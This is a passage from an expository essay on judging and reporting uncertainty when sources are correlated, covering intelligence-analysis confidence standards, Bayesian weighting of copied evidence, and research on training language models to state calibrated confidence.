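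de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2021), in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, also consider the worst case but reach the opposite advice, because they choose a policy before the signals arrive. They prove that when there are two possible states of the world and two possible actions, no policy has a better worst case than relying on the single best source and ignoring the rest. Here, a single signal gives 14%, which is below 25%, so the decision-maker should not act however many signals agree.

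A policy of acting whenever all twelve signals support the claim shows the reason for the disagreement. If the signals are independent, they all agree so rarely that the policy lowers average harm per case by less than 0.001 compared with never acting. If they are copies, they often all support false claims, and the policy raises average harm by 0.18, from 0.30 to 0.48. The first rule leaves this out because it is applied after the twelve signals have agreed and doesn't account for how unlikely their agreement was under independence.

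De Oliveira and colleagues suggest that choosing a policy in advance is more natural for guidelines that apply to many cases, while judging the worst case afterwards may suit a single decision. A research assistant uses the same method to answer many questions, so the case for choosing in advance seems stronger here.

Relying on one source may lose little. In another of their examples, doctors must decide whether to give a treatment that helps patients with Covid but harms those with flu. They know how common coughs and fevers are in each disease, but not how the two symptoms are related. Treating only patients with a cough guarantees an average benefit of 8.5. If the symptoms were independent within each disease, the best policy would be to treat anyone with a cough or without a fever, since fever is more common with flu, and the average benefit would be 8.75. But under the least favourable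 correlation, that policy would yield only 7.5.

Their result still leaves reason to read more than one source, because an assistant could rely on different sources for different parts of a question. When the doctors also have a treatment for flu, for example, the best policy uses the cough to decide on the Covid treatment and the fever to decide on the flu treatment. This policy guarantees 17, while using either symptom alone guarantees 15.

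### How provenance narrows the range

An assistant that knows where some of its signals came from can limit its caution to those that may share an origin. Engineers use a version of covariance intersection called split covariance intersection, which separates each estimate into an independent part and a part whose correlations are unknown, and applies the cautious weights only to the second part. An assistant can do much the same with Wu's formula by setting $\rho$ to 1 within any group of signals that may share an origin.

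Suppose the assistant finds that nine of the twelve passages are exact copies of one press release, but it cannot trace the other three. There are then between one and four separate origins:

| Separate origins | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14% |
| 2 | 20% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 4 | 36% |

The range has shrunk from 14–94% to 14–36%, but it still includes the 25% threshold. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* describes the gap between the cautious answer and the independent one as the loss from not knowing the correlation, and as a reason to measure it. Here the assistant needs to find out whether there are at least three origins, because the decision-maker should act if there are. If it can show that two of the remaining passages are independent of the press release and of each other, the range becomes 27–36%, and the assistant need not trace the last passage. If two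 of them turn out to come from the press release as well, the probability is at most 20%, and the decision-maker should not act.

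## The case for stating a probability and, separately, how firm its basis is

Even after tracing what it can, an assistant may still have a range as wide as 14–36% when its reader has to make a decision. Intelligence agencies handle this by stating the probability of a claim and, separately, their basis confidence, which rates the evidence behind the claim.

### Directive 203

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees US intelligence agencies, sets out their rules in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). For every major judgement, analysts must explain how likely the event or development is and how confident they are in the basis for that judgement. They must express likelihood in fixed terms, each with its own range of probabilities. British agencies use a similar list, the Probability Yardstick, which appears in the UK government's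 *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

| US terms | US range | British term | British range |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | remote chance | above 0% to about 5% |
| very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
| unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | unlikely | about 25–35% |
| roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | realistic possibility | about 40% to just under 50% |
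| likely, probable | 55–80% | likely, probable | about 55–75% |
| very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | highly likely | about 80–90% |
| almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | almost certain | about 95% to just under 100% |

These terms are too coarse for some decisions. In the American list, "unlikely" covers 20% to 45%, so the decision-maker with the 25% threshold can't tell from the word alone whether to act. The British "unlikely" starts at about 25%, so it would mostly favour acting. The British agencies prefer words because numbers can look more precise than the evidence allows, but a research assistant can give both words and numbers.

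The 2015 text remains in force, essentially unchanged. Later amendments cover matters such as annual analyst training and the position of the ombuds who hears complaints about analytic standards. The U.S. Intelligence Community dates the latest approval to June 2023, and the directive was still on ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, in July 2026.

An analyst who uses a confidence level, such as "high confidence", must not put it in the same sentence as a degree of likelihood. "We have low confidence that an attack is likely" breaks this rule and leaves the reader unsure what probability is meant. An analyst could write instead: "An attack is likely. Our confidence in this judgement is low, because it rests on one source."

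The rule came from readers' complaints. Senior officials had trouble with assessments that combined the two scales, according to a critique of confidence levels that National Intelligence University staff wrote in 2019 (National Intelligence University, 2024). In 2013 Robert Cardillo, a deputy director of national intelligence, told analysts to separate the scales in the president's daily briefing and in National Intelligence Council work. ODNI extended the rule to all agencies two years later.

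The 2002 estimate on Iraq shows what can happen without such a rule. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, point out that its "high confidence" could have meant at least two things. The analysts may have thought the claim was about 90% likely, or that it was about 60% likely, with wide agreement on that figure. There was little discussion at the time of which they meant.

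### What makes a basis firm

Directive 203 doesn't define high, moderate or low confidence. It only lists factors that may affect confidence, including the logic of the argument, the quantity and quality of the sources, and the analysts' understanding of the topic. The British scheme has the same three levels but a more explicit test, in which analysts rate the information base, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex and volatile the subject is. They also write a short statement of where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, what would reduce it.

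The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, rates confidence on a grid with evidence on one axis and expert agreement on the other. Confidence is highest where both are strong. Friedman and Zeckhauser see a good reason to rate the two separately, because climate scientists may all work from detailed simulations and still reach different conclusions when their models or data differ.

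In medicine, many guideline panels use GRADE, which rates the certainty of evidence about a treatment as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies at low. Reviewers then lower the rating if the studies are biased, imprecise or inconsistent with each other, if they concern different patients or outcomes from the ones in question, or if unfavourable results seem to have gone unpublished. They can also raise it, for example if the effect is very large.

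Twelve copies of one press release could score well on both the quantity and the agreement of evidence. The IPCC's guidance partly guards against this by treating evidence as most robust when it comes from several independent lines of work. Systematic reviewers in medicine usually merge all the reports of one trial before they rate anything, so that each trial counts once. A research assistant similarly needs to group documents that share a source before it rates its evidence, or the number of documents will make the basis look firmer than it is.

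The number of origins isn't sufficient either. Friedman and Zeckhauser object to treating the number of sources as a measure of confidence in itself, because a single source can be decisive. One credible eyewitness, for example, can justify a conviction. In the running example, the number of origins matters a great deal because each is right only 60% of the time. If one of the twelve passages were a court record that settled the question, the origins of the other eleven would hardly matter.

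### Two judgements of 60%

The philosophical case for also stating how firm a probability's basis is goes back to the economist John Maynard Keynes. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), he distinguished the probability of a conclusion from the weight of the evidence behind it. New evidence can move the probability up or down, but it always adds weight.

Suppose an assistant wants to know how likely the next claim from a website is to be true. At first it considers every accuracy rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. After it has checked $n$ claims and found $s$ of them true, Bayes' rule gives the next claim a probability of

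$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

The assistant has checked three claims on one site and found two true. On another site it has checked 998 and found 599 true. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one true and one false claim to each count, gives a 60% chance that the next claim is true on either site (3/5 and 600/1,000). If the next claim on each site is false, the first estimate drops to 50% and the second to 59.9%. After ten false claims in a row, they would be 20% and 59.4%.

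The philosopher Brian Skyrms called this kind of stability resilience. Resilience usually grows with weight, but not always. Suppose an assistant treats twelve signals as independent and has a fairly stable estimate of 94%. If it then finds that some of the pages were copied from others, it has more evidence than before, but its estimate is much less stable.

Someone who had to bet on the next claim right away should treat the two sites alike. Friedman and Zeckhauser note that in classical decision theory, a probability has the same consequences whether the evidence behind it is solid or ambiguous. Resilience matters when the decision-maker can gather more evidence before deciding.

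Suppose an assistant gives the claim a probability of 26%. With the same harms as before (1 for acting on a false claim, 3 for missing a true one), the expected harm is 0.74 for acting and 0.78 for not acting, so acting is narrowly better. But suppose the 26% comes from an 85% chance that all twelve signals are copies, which would make the right answer 14%, and a 15% chance that they are independent, which would make it 94%. If someone traces the passages first, the decision-maker will act only if the signals prove independent. Expected harm is then

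$$0.85\times(3\times 0.14)+0.15\times(1\times 0.06)\approx 0.37$$

which is half the harm expected from acting at once. If the assistant had instead already traced everything and arrived at 26%, more tracing would gain nothing. The probability is the same in both cases, but only in the first should the decision-maker be willing to pay for further research.

### Three meanings of one label

A single confidence level doesn't show how resilient an estimate is, because it also covers other things. Friedman and Zeckhauser distinguish three.

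The first is the reliability of the available evidence, which they measure by how much the estimate depends on what the analyst believed at the start. In the running example, twelve independent signals give an estimate of 94% from a prior of 10% and 99% from a prior of 50%, so the prior hardly matters. If the signals are all copies of one signal, the same two priors give 14% and 60%, so the estimate mostly reflects the prior.

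How firm a probability's basis is also depends on the range of reasonable opinion, meaning how far apart sensible people's estimates could be. Before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound in Pakistan, the head of the CIA team searching for him put the chance that he was there at 95%. The agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, put it at 60%. When President Obama asked about the difference, Morell explained that his experience with Iraq had made him wary of circumstantial evidence.

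Responsiveness to new information is how far the estimate is likely to move if the analysts keep working with the time and resources they actually have. An estimate can be firm in this sense even when the evidence is poor. By the spring of 2011, intelligence officials had run out of feasible ways to find out who lived in the compound. The evidence was no more reliable than in the previous autumn and the analysts still disagreed, but they were no longer likely to learn much by waiting, and Obama ordered the raid.

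These meanings also explain a disagreement about which combinations make sense. The National Intelligence University's critique describes as nonsensical an analyst's statement that one country will "almost certainly" invade another, followed by the caveat that confidence in this judgement is low. Yet Friedman and Zeckhauser describe a similar real case. In 2007 the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, had no doubt that a reactor in Syria was part of a weapons programme, but he couldn't find the programme's other parts. He told President Bush that he could offer the judgement only with low confidence. Bush decided not to strike. Analysts thought the reactor was years away from producing weapons-grade material, so there was time to learn more.

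If low confidence means that a judgement rests mainly on background knowledge, Hayden's statement is coherent. A doctor can be nearly certain that a patient doesn't have a rare disease before running a single test. If it means that the estimate may well move a long way, the university's objection has some force. A rational estimate $p$ has to equal the average of the values it might take after further evidence, because otherwise the analyst should already have changed it. The standard deviation of those future values can therefore be at most

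$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

The standard deviation of the revisions an analyst should expect to an estimate is at most 50 percentage points if the estimate is 50%, but at most 17 if it is 97%, so an analyst who is nearly certain and also expects large revisions in either direction has made a mistake.

In practice, the agencies haven't agreed on what a confidence level means. According to the university's critique, all of them gave the most weight to source quality, but some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the possibility of deception. They seemed to rate many products "moderate" by default. A research assistant that attached "moderate confidence" to everything would add little information to its probabilities.

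### Proposed repairs

The university's staff set out four options: define the levels better and make all agencies use them the same way, rebuild the concept behind them, replace them, or leave them unchanged. They doubted better guidance would be enough, because years of revised guidance had not ended the confusion.

Friedman and Zeckhauser would split the confidence label into three parts: what the evidence is, how far apart reasonable estimates are, and what further work could change. This seems well suited to a research assistant, which can give each part in a sentence.

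Jackisch (2026), in *From Outside View to Intelligence Estimate*, goes in the other direction and folds confidence into the probability. Jackisch works at a methodology lab of the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, and argues that the people who use intelligence need one usable number. The analyst starts from the base rate, which is how often such things happen in comparable cases, and proposes a departure from it on the strength of the particular case. Confidence determines how much of that departure to allow. It depends on the quantity and quality of the evidence, the analyst's expertise and how predictable the phenomenon is. The simplest rule of this kind is

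$$p=b+c\,(v-b)$$

where $b$ is the base rate, $v$ is the probability suggested by the particular case, and $c$ is a weight between 0 and 1. With a base rate of 10%, a case-specific estimate of 94% and a weight of 0.2, the result is 27%. That is close to the 26% from the effective number of signals, and for a good reason: on the log-odds scale, that formula also shrinks the evidence towards the prior, by a factor of 2.8/12, or 0.23.

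Such a rule prevents an analyst from reporting 94% with "low confidence" and leaving the reader to work out how the label changes the number. But if the assistant judges the quantity of evidence by counting documents, duplicates will raise both the case-specific estimate and the weight it gets. The single number also doesn't show how resilient it is, so an assistant that uses the rule should still show the three inputs.

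Jackisch's proposal settles whether readers should lower a probability when they see that its basis is weak, which the two-part format leaves open. They shouldn't have to, because the assistant should already have allowed for the weak basis when it calculated the probability. The assistant should also say that it has done this. Otherwise one reader will take 26% at face value and another will discount it a second time.

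### What readers make of the words

Official probability terms are only useful if readers understand them as the writers do. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) found that organisations' lists of terms vary greatly and that few had ever been tested empirically. In *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) re-analysed an experiment by Wintle and colleagues, using their own measure of agreement because they considered the original too harsh. They still concluded that the agencies' methods do not give writers and readers a shared understanding of the terms.

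Free wording is probably worse. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) had four language models write hedged answers, then asked online workers to rate how confident 10,000 of them sounded from 0 to 100, with five ratings per answer. The researchers kept only ratings within one standard deviation of the average that careful workers gave for the intended level of confidence. About a quarter of the 50,000 ratings met this standard, and only 1,622 answers had at least three left. Some workers had ignored the instructions, so these figures exaggerate how much attentive readers disagree.

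Besides hedges, the length of an explanation affects how confident readers are in an answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge how likely a model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions were to be correct. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they saw its ordinary explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even though the answers were no more accurate. Their judgements improved when the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence. Length is a particular problem for research assistants because their reports are long, and twelve cited passages may raise a reader's confidence above the stated probability.

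### What models mean by the same words

Language models match common probability words to numbers much as people do. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) gave 19 models eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", and asked them ten times what probability each expression conveys. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers compared the answers with a summary of 20 studies of human readers.

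The models put the words in the same order as people did and agreed with them almost perfectly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For most other words, the models' figures were somewhat higher. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% among models and 37% among people. "Possible" is a poor word for a report because human readers are split between taking it to mean almost no chance and taking it to mean nearly 50%. People's average figures for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to only 85%, while the models' add up to about 96%.

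These tests show how a model interprets a word on its own, but not that it will write "likely" when it is about 70% sure. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, examined this with 13 models and 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's internal confidence in a sentence by sampling more answers to the same question and counting how many did not contradict the sentence. For each hedging phrase, they averaged this confidence across the sentences in which the model used the phrase.

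That average was a reasonable guide to new questions from the same set, but a worse one for other sets. For GPT-5, the typical error rose from 11 to 26 percentage points, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro from 8 to 12. Most models seemed to rank the phrases consistently across sets, but for several this was largely because they were more confident when they didn't hedge at all. For one large Qwen model, the rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 once the researchers left out unhedged sentences. So a reader who has learned what "probably" means in a model's answers about history can't assume it means the same in its answers about medicine.

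Asking for a number doesn't solve the problem. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 30 open-weight models to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. On eight classification tasks, the ratings had an average correlation of only 0.135 with the probabilities the models internally assigned to their answers. Internal probability is an imperfect guide to accuracy, but a correlation this low means the ratings carried little of the information the models had.

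Tao and colleagues compared confidence stated in words with confidence stated in numbers by converting hedged answers into probabilities. The table shows their results for GPT-5-mini on three sets of factual questions. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The other measure is the chance that a correct answer gets more confidence than a wrong one.

| Question set | Calibration error, words | Calibration error, numbers | Correct ranked above wrong, words | Correct ranked above wrong, numbers |
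|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.34 | 0.29 | 81% | 81% |
| NQ-Open | 0.21 | 0.32 | 60% | 74% |
| PopQA | 0.23 | 0.33 | 67% | 79% |

The words had the smaller calibration error on two of the three sets, while the numbers were as good or better at separating correct answers from wrong ones. The model had instructions to hedge when uncertain; without them, its worded confidence was worse on every measure here. Neither format is clearly better for a model expressing confidence it has not calculated. If an assistant combines its signals by an explicit calculation, a better option is for a program to look up the term that matches the resulting probability in a published list, so that the term always means the same thing, whatever the subject.

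### Do readers use a second statement?

Readers might ignore a separate statement of how firm a probability's basis is, or treat it as another probability. Friedman and Zeckhauser tested this with 223 national security professionals at the National War College. The participants read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a restriction on air travel. Each scenario gave a probability, such as a 60% or 75% chance that the hostages were in a certain compound. It then described, in separate phrases, how much reliable evidence the analysts had, how much they disagreed and whether more study could change their estimate. The researchers varied each element at random.

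All four elements affected the participants' judgements. The probability, the disagreement and the responsiveness to new information each had a statistically significant effect on support for action, while the effect of the evidence's reliability narrowly missed significance ($p=0.06$). Responsiveness affected willingness to wait at least twice as much as it affected any other answer, as the theory recommends. The table gives the average agreement, on a scale from 1 to 7, that decision-makers should gather more information first.

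| | More study could change the estimate | More study is unlikely to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts disagree substantially | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Analysts disagree little | 5.19 | 4.31 |

The participants wanted to wait when more study could help, whether or not the analysts disagreed. They were more willing to go ahead when more study could not help, but less so if the analysts disagreed.

Untrained people can also make these distinctions in their own judgements. In a second experiment, 1,000 online participants each forecast ten political events and rated the three kinds of confidence on five-point scales. They gave all three the same rating only 17% of the time, and in a quarter of cases two of the ratings differed by at least three points. For example, when forecasting whether Hillary Clinton would win the 2016 election, participants generally thought they had unusually reliable evidence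 and were unlikely to change their minds, but also that reasonable people could disagree.

Both experiments used plain descriptions such as "little reliable evidence", so they support explaining the basis more than using labels like "moderate confidence". The scenarios were also short and invented. A decision-maker with a long report and little time may pay less attention to the statement about the basis, which is a reason to put it directly after the probability.

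### A statement for the twelve signals

In the running example, the assistant could trace nine of the twelve passages to one press release but could not trace the other three. The passages could therefore have one, two, three or four separate origins, which would make the probability 14%, 20%, 27% or 36% respectively. If the assistant considers these four possibilities equally likely after seeing all the passages agree, it should state the average probability, 24%, which is "unlikely" in Directive 203's terms.

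The decision-maker with the 25% threshold should not act on that figure, but should ask for more tracing if it is cheap. Not acting now has an expected harm of 0.73. If the decision-maker could first learn the true number of origins, expected harm would be 0.60. The statement should therefore make clear that three or more origins would change the decision. It should also say how much a new signal would matter, since tracing may fail. The assistant could write:

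> The claim is unlikely to be true, with a probability of about 24% that already allows for the weaknesses described below. Confidence in the basis for this estimate is low. All twelve passages support the claim, but nine are copies of one press release and the origins of the other three are unknown. The evidence therefore comes from one to four separate origins, each right about 60% of the time. The estimate also depends heavily on the assumption that the claim had a 10% probability before the search. If the three untraced passages also come from the press release, the probability is 14%. If they are independent of it and of each other, it is 36%. Evidence of at least three separate origins would raise the probability above the 25% at which action is justified. One new independent report of the same quality would raise the present estimate to about 33% if it supported the claim, or lower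 it to about 18% if it contradicted it.

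## The case for trusting only confidence that has been trained and scored

The 24% in that statement depends on assumptions about the signals, the prior and the number of origins that nobody has checked. On the empirical view, careful arithmetic and a frank account of the evidence don't make up for that. The test is how many claims have proved true when the same assistant, working in the same way, gave them about 24%. A decision-maker can rely on the number if roughly a quarter have, even if nobody can explain how the assistant reached it, but not if half have, however good the explanation.

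### How good stated confidence is today

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested flagship models from six developers in September 2026. Each model had to answer 41 questions about invented financial documents three times, by searching a folder and linking facts from several files, and state its confidence from 0 to 100. The models got 83% to 89% of the answers right when the folder held only relevant documents, and 67.5% to 80.5% when it also held irrelevant ones. The table shows the results with irrelevant documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, whose confidence varied least, and Anthropic's Fable 5, whose confidence best separated right answers from wrong ones.

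| Stated confidence | GPT-5.6-sol: answers | GPT-5.6-sol: right | Fable 5: answers | Fable 5: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100 | 118 | 81% | 81 | 89% |
| 80–89 | 3 | 33% | 26 | 65% |
| 60–79 | 2 | 0% | 5 | 100% |
| 0–59 | 0 | – | 6 | 17% |

GPT-5.6-sol's stated confidence averaged 98% in the top group, about 17 points above its accuracy. It ran out of search budget on about 25 questions and got only 44% of those right, but only five of its answers in the whole test had a stated confidence below 90%. Fable 5 was overconfident by about five points in its top group.

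The averages in each group also give approximate Brier scores. GPT-5.6-sol scored about 0.19, worse than the 0.17 it would have got by stating its average accuracy, 79%, for every answer. Fable 5 scored about 0.14, slightly better than the 0.16 it would have got in the same way, so its confidence carried some information about individual answers. These figures probably make both models look worse than they were, because Sánchez's grading program rejected some correct answers, for example when a date was in an unexpected format. Across all six models, 72% of the answers marked wrong had a stated confidence of 80 or more, but that share fell to about 50% after a provisional regrading.

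Smaller models do much worse. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, gave four open models of seven or eight billion parameters three retrieved Wikipedia passages per question. The models' calibration error, averaged over four question sets, was between 0.41 and 0.58. The researchers then gave two of the models a passage containing the right answer, either alone or with two unhelpful passages. Adding passages that supported a wrong answer increased the calibration error by about a third, while confidence stayed about the same. Adding irrelevant passages made the models more confident.

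Irrelevant text had a different effect when it replaced the good evidence. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) tested older models and found that GPT-4o's average confidence on 200 science questions fell from 92.5% with no evidence to 86% with an irrelevant passage. The larger risk for a research assistant may therefore be a good source surrounded by useless ones, which a web search often returns.

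Forecasts of real events are a cleaner test, because nobody knows the answers when the model states its confidence. The AIA Forecaster system had a Brier score of 0.114 before its adjustment. That is far below 0.25, the score for always stating 50%, but the comparison is hard to interpret without knowing how often the events happened. If 13% of them happened, stating 13% every time would have scored about as well. Calibration can also vary with the subject, as the Polymarket and DBnomics results showed.

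### Why the Brier score rewards the true probability

Suppose a claim is true with probability $p$ and the assistant states $q$. The penalty is $(1-q)^2$ if the claim is true and $q^2$ if it is false, so the expected penalty is

$$\begin{aligned}
&p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\\
&=q^2-2pq+p\\
&=(q-p)^2+p(1-p)
\end{aligned}$$

The assistant can change only $q$, and the penalty is smallest when $q=p$. Even a perfectly calibrated statement incurs the remaining term, $p(1-p)$. This term is largest when $p$ is 50% and approaches zero as $p$ nears 0% or 100%, so an assistant can reduce it only by finding evidence that separates true claims from false ones.

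### Rewards for accurate confidence

Developers train most reasoning models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes high-reward responses more likely. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a lucky guess earns as much as a well-supported answer, and the stated confidence doesn't affect the reward. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained an eight-billion-parameter model this way on mathematics. Its average confidence on competition problems rose from about 88% to more than 98%, and it became more overconfident even though its reasoning improved.

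Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a Brier penalty to the reward, a method they call RLCR. The model reasons about the question, gives an answer, analyses how that answer could be wrong and states a confidence $q$. Its reward is

$$a-(q-a)^2$$

where $a$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, a wrong one at 90% earns −0.81, and a wrong one at 10% earns −0.01.

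Under the Brier penalty alone, a model could avoid any penalty by giving answers that are certainly wrong and stating 0%. Adding the correctness reward removes this incentive. When the model states the true probability $p$ that its answer is right, the full reward averages $p-p(1-p)=p^2$. This rises with $p$, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, doesn't have this property when simply added to the correctness reward. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% would earn 0.

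Damani and colleagues used RLCR to train a seven-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. They removed none, one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, so the model had to learn to be less confident when evidence was missing. Its calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and accuracy was nearly the same (62.1% and 63.0%). The reward mattered more than the written analysis of uncertainty. Prompting the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its error only to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an error of 0.09 without that analysis.

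*Rewarding Doubt*, by Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), describes a safe way to use the logarithmic score. The model first answers, then states its confidence from 0 to 10 in a separate step. Training rewards only the stated confidence, with $\log q$ if the answer was right and $\log(1-q)$ if it was wrong, so deliberately wrong answers bring no advantage. On trivia questions, the method cut an eight-billion-parameter model's calibration error from 0.35 to 0.02. The model gave a right answer more confidence than a wrong one 86% of the time, up from 59%.

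Ma and colleagues also separate the two goals, but train the reasoning and the confidence together. They argue that using a single reward for both can hold back accuracy. If an overconfident model is more often right when it is more confident, training that makes confident responses rarer also makes right answers rarer. Their method therefore rewards the reasoning only for correctness, and the confidence only for being close to a target. The target combines whether this answer was right with the share of right answers among the model's attempts at the same question. If the target were only whether this answer was right, the reward would favour stating 100% whenever an answer was more likely right than wrong. On five sets of mathematics problems, the method matched the accuracy of ordinary reinforcement learning and reduced calibration error from 0.435 before training to 0.128.

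DualStake, the method Xu and colleagues developed for research agents, trains the model to state its confidence twice, after the last retrieval and after the final answer. Each confidence is a stake $c$ that the model wins if it is right and loses if it is wrong, and the reward clips $c$ to between 0.1 and 0.9. On eight question sets, calibration error fell from 0.518 under ordinary reinforcement learning to 0.178, while accuracy stayed at about 37%. RLCR's error was 0.188 in the same test.

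The stake is not a proper scoring rule, though. If an answer is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is $(2p-1)c$, which is linear in $c$. A model whose answer has a 60% chance of being right therefore maximizes its expected reward by staking 0.9, and one with a 40% chance by staking 0.1. The good results may be partly due to training that stopped before reaching that optimum. DualStake also trains both confidence numbers to predict whether the answer is right, so the confidence after retrieval is not a separate judgement of the evidence, as basis confidence would be.

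Stated numbers can also remain too coarse. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that models trained with RLCR or with Ma and colleagues' method effectively used fewer than ten different values, and that right and wrong answers often shared the same one. A decision-maker with a threshold of 25% needs to tell 20% from 30%. Fan and colleagues instead reserve two tokens in the model's vocabulary, read the confidence from their relative probability, and train that value directly with a squared-error penalty. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces part of the problem to the start of training, when a model's stated confidence is concentrated on a few values and training seldom tries others. Adding a preparatory stage to spread out the stated confidence improved calibration across 16 benchmarks.

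Some training teaches models to match their confidence to their consistency rather than to their correctness. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers to each question, measured how far they contradicted one another, and trained models to hedge accordingly. On a scale where 0.5 means that hedges are unrelated to consistency and 1 means that they match it perfectly, one model's score rose from 0.52 to 0.78. Such hedges indicate when a model would have answered differently on another try. But if twelve copies of a press release lead a model to the same wrong answer every time, the method would train it to sound certain.

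### Training on exact probabilities

An outcome shows whether a claim was true, but not how probable the evidence made it. Researchers can calculate that probability in an artificial world and train a model on it. Such Bayesian teaching can improve language models' probabilistic reasoning, according to a finding by Qiu and colleagues that Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report later the same year in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) compares two kinds of training on a flight recommendation task. A model trained on the outputs of an optimal Bayesian model came close to Bayesian behaviour, while one trained on the true answers fell short of it.

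Huang and colleagues applied this idea to reports with a shared origin. Each of their invented cases gives a prior probability, every source's record of correct and incorrect measurements, and links showing which report came from which. Suppose a source has been right five times and wrong three times. By Laplace's rule, its next report has a 60% chance of being right and a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If another report repeats it, the combined ratio stays at 1.5. A second measurement by the same source raises the ratio to 2.1, while a measurement by another source with the same record raises it to 2.25. The same source's second measurement adds slightly less because both of its measurements depend on the same unknown reliability.

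The researchers trained two models of about four billion parameters on 4,000 groups of such cases. One version of the training used only the exact probabilities. The other also penalised a model for changing its answer when a report was just a copy, and for responding differently to the same new measurement depending on how many copies came before it. After eight rounds of copying, the Qwen model with the simpler training had shifted by an average of 1.01 in log-odds, enough to turn 50% into 73%. With the added penalties, the shift was 0.09, which turns 50% into 52%.

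A model could achieve that by ignoring all new reports, so Huang and colleagues also compared reports with the same author and content that differed only in whether the text called them a copy or a new measurement. With the simpler training, the Qwen model made about 3% of the distinction it should have made. With the additional penalties, it made about 78%. But the links between reports were always present and correct, and the researchers read the probability from the model's choice between yes and no instead of asking for a number. When the tests used prior probabilities and source records outside the training range, the new method produced less accurate probabilities than the simpler training, although its updates were still better.

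These results weaken the contrast between the empirical and Bayesian views. To calculate the training targets, someone has to specify how the reports depend on each other. The empirical approach therefore still uses an explicit model, but developers apply it before deployment instead of on each question.

### The assistant that always states the base rate

Most companies that build on a commercial model can't train it for calibration. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, points out that such training needs labelled data and often access to the model's internals, which most commercial interfaces don't give. A company can still record how often past answers were right and use that record to adjust the confidence it reports for new ones. If answers given with 98% confidence have been right 81% of the time, it can report 81% instead.

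For GPT-5.6-sol in Sánchez's test, this would assign the same confidence to 118 of 123 answers. That confidence would be well calibrated but almost useless for deciding which answers to check. The standard counterexample to judging an assistant by calibration alone is the extreme case of this. If 10% of the claims it examines are true, an assistant can state 10% every time and be perfectly calibrated without reading anything.

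The table compares it with three assistants that read twelve signals about many such claims. Each signal is right 60% of the time. The last column gives the average harm to the decision-maker with the 25% threshold, in the same units as before.

| Assistant | Calibrated? | Brier score | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always states 10% | yes | 0.090 | 0.30 |
| Reads twelve copies and counts them as one signal | yes | 0.089 | 0.30 |
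| Reads twelve independent signals and combines them correctly | yes | 0.071 | 0.22 |
| Reads twelve copies and counts them as independent | no | 0.355 | 0.48 |

A developer who looked only at calibration would rate the first three assistants equally. The Brier score distinguishes them, because the term $p(1-p)$ shrinks when an assistant uses informative evidence. Supporters of the empirical view can answer the counterexample by requiring a good score under a proper scoring rule and comparing it with the score for stating the base rate. The gain from real evidence can look small on this scale. Correctly combining twelve independent signals lowers the Brier score by only 0.019, but it prevents more than a quarter of the harm.

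Xu and colleagues' comparison included a result close to the counterexample. Temperature scaling, which adjusts a trained model's confidence with a single correction factor, had the lowest average calibration error of the methods they tested, 0.151. But its confidence ranked a right answer above a wrong one only 54% of the time, barely better than chance, and its Brier score was 0.249, about what always stating 50% confidence would give.

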